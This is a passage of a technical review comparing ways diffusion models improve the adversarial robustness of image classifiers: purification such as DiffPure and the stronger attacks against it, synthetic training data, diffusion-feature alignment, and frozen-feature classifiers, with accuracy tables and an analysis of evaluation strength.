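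Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 at each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image hides an L-infinity perturbation of 8/255, or 0.031, in any single value. But the perturbation's total length (its L2 norm) can be 1.74, while the noise still has a standard deviation of only 0.1 along any one direction in the space of images. The perturbation can therefore be about 17 standard deviations long in its own direction, which is too large for the noise to hide. Its removal then depends on whether the diffusion model treats it as unnatural.

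DiffPure is difficult to attack for two of the reasons that Athalye and colleagues listed in 2018. The gradient must pass through a long chain of network evaluations, and random noise makes each run different. They handled randomness by averaging the gradient over many draws before each step. Applying such methods to DiffPure takes a lot of memory and computation, and early tests used too little. DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.29% under attack with perturbations of up to 8/255. Stronger attacks by Chen and colleagues and in *ADBM* cut this to about 45%.

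| Purifier | Data | First reported | After a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, L2 | 98.9% | 55% |
| Defense-GAN with a perfect search | MNIST, L2 | Not tested | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 46% | 9% |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 71.29% | 44.53% |

DiffPure's remaining accuracy of 45% is much higher than PixelDefend's 9%, so the better generative model seems to have helped. But Athalye and colleagues measured a similar 47% for adversarial training alone in 2018, and an adversarially trained network labels an image in a single pass. Huang and colleagues cite a further attack, DiffHammer (2024), as evidence that adaptive attacks can exploit purifiers that rely on randomness.

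Randomness also makes it unclear what should count as a successful attack. For two other random defences, Athalye and colleagues also applied a strict rule that counted an attack as successful only if the image got a wrong label in all ten runs. This rule favours the defender, because an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly needs only one wrong label. If purification fails in 20% of runs on some image, the strict rule would almost never count the attack as successful, but at least one of ten submissions would get a wrong label 89% of the time.

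### Synthetic images for adversarial training

The other use of generative models is to produce training data. The generative model is absent when the classifier runs, so an attacker can't bypass it. Adversarial training needs a lot of data. With too little, the training loss keeps falling while accuracy under attack on new images gets worse, a problem known as robust overfitting. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, but a diffusion model trained on them can generate millions more with labels. The classifier then trains on adversarial versions of both the real and the generated images.

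Huang and colleagues report results for this method under AutoAttack at the L-infinity limits that RobustBench uses, which are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The last column of the table shows accuracy under L2 attacks with limits of 0.5 and 2.0. The networks were not trained on L2 attacks. WRN stands for Wide-ResNet, and the numbers after it give the depth and width. ConvNeXt-B is a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

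| Data and network | Synthetic images | Clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | None | 84.62% | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | 70.25% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | None | 71.91% | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 74.40% | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | None | 73.75% | 51.62% | 53.26% |
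| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 74.67% | 54.88% | 50.75% |

The ImageNet rows give the clearest comparison because the two models in each pair share an architecture and a pretrained starting point. Synthetic images added 4.9 points of robust accuracy for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for the transformer. Clean accuracy also rose, which is unusual for a defence. However, the transformer lost 2.5 points of robust accuracy against L2 attacks.

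On CIFAR-10, the network trained without synthetic images is deeper than the other two and trained for fewer epochs (passes through the data), so the eight-point gain from the first million images is less certain. Its extra depth is unlikely to explain its lower accuracy, though. Going from one million to 20 million images added another four points, but training was also six times as long. Longer training alone seems to explain little of this gain, since doubling the number of epochs with one million images added only 0.6 points.

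It is still unclear why the images help. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality is not the main factor, and they point to earlier evidence that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones. They also measured how many independent directions in its internal features a network needs to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. Synthetic data lowered the number from 14 to 11, so the network seems to rely on a smaller set of features that generalise well.

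### Borrowing a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model computes internal features when it removes noise, and Huang and colleagues used these as a second source of help. During training, the classifier receives an adversarial version of an image. A fixed diffusion model receives the clean version with slight noise and the correct label. A small extra network translates the classifier's features into the diffusion model's format, and the loss becomes

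L = L_AT − λ · cos(translated classifier features, diffusion features),

where L_AT is the usual adversarial training loss, cos measures how closely two sets of features point in the same direction, and λ is 1.2. The classifier thus learns to give an attacked image the features that a diffusion model finds in the clean one. Once training ends, the diffusion model and the extra network are no longer needed. The method adds about 4% to training time on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet.

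The gains against the attack used in training were small. With 50 million synthetic images, a vision transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B rose from 54.34% to 56.42%, and ViT-B/16 from 54.88% to 55.53%. Gains against L2 attacks were usually larger. ViT-B/16 gained 5.1 points against them on ImageNet, which more than made up for what it had lost through synthetic images.

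The 72.03% and 56.42% are the highest robust accuracies in these experiments but not leaderboard records, because the comparison omits some rival methods that build on the same recipe, such as the one in a 2024 scaling study by Brian Bartoldson and co-authors. Huang and colleagues note that all competitive entries on RobustBench use adversarial training.

They also tested whether the denoising objective matters. They took the same kind of network as the diffusion model's encoder, trained it to classify slightly noisy images, and used its features as the target instead. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one million synthetic images was 62.62%, below the 63.35% without any target and the 64.09% with diffusion features. This agrees with a result from the development of RDC, where a network trained only to classify noisy inputs had no robustness. Features from three other large pretrained image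 models made training collapse. Learning to remove noise therefore seems to produce features that help robustness, even when a discriminative network does the classifying.

### Classifiers on frozen features

The option that requires the least training is to leave the diffusion model unchanged and train only a small classification layer on its features. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, this took 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. The method first adds a fixed amount of noise to the input, and that amount largely determines clean and robust accuracy. With one type of layer, tested against a 20-step projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, low noise gave 88% clean and 2% robust accuracy, medium noise gave 85% and 25%, and higher noise gave 73% and 39%.

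The highest reported accuracy under AutoAttack is 56%, for a version with 73% clean accuracy. This figure cannot be right if all the tests used the same images. AutoAttack combines several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail, so accuracy under AutoAttack cannot exceed accuracy under any one of its components. Yet one component, run separately, reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 44%. Accuracy after ten steps of PGD was slightly higher than clean accuracy, which is another sign of a failing attack. Even the figures in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* place the method below the best adversarially trained networks, and the stronger attack by Huang and colleagues makes the gap look much wider. The method still offers a modest benefit for little computation, mainly against small perturbations.

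### The three uses side by side

The table compares the multi-head version of RDC, DiffPure, and the best CIFAR-10 network of Huang and colleagues. The robust accuracies are for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

| | Classification by synthesis (RDC) | Purification (DiffPure) | Training aid (synthetic images and diffusion features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 75.67%, on 512 images | About 45%, down from 71.29% | 72.03% |
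| Cost at test time | 1.43 seconds per image, about 140 times an ordinary network | Many denoising steps, then the classifier | One pass through the classifier |
| Cost in training | A diffusion model and a faster copy of it | A diffusion model; works with an existing classifier | A diffusion model, up to 50 million images, and about 270 GPU-hours of adversarial training |
| Attacks not trained for | 82.03% under L2 attacks of size 0.5 | No attack used in training, so none favoured | 73.68% under L2 attacks of size 0.5 |
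| Strength of evaluation | Moderate: approximate gradients for the full version | Good after two re-evaluations | Strong: no randomness, exact gradients, standard attacks |

The 270 GPU-hours is an estimate based on the reported two minutes per epoch on four GPUs, over 2,000 epochs. It does not include the time needed to generate the images.

RDC's lead over the training aid under L-infinity attacks is 3.6 points, which is about the sampling error of a test on 512 images, and the attack on RDC was the weaker of the two. The L2 figures are more favourable to classification by synthesis, since neither system trained against L2 attacks and the gap is more than eight points, but part of that gap also depends on approximate gradients. The plain diffusion classifier, whose test did not need them, is 3.3 points ahead of the adversarially trained network, which is again within the sampling error.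 When the kind of attack is known in advance, adversarial training is the better choice on these figures, since the network trained against L2 changes kept 84.77% in Chen and colleagues' tests.
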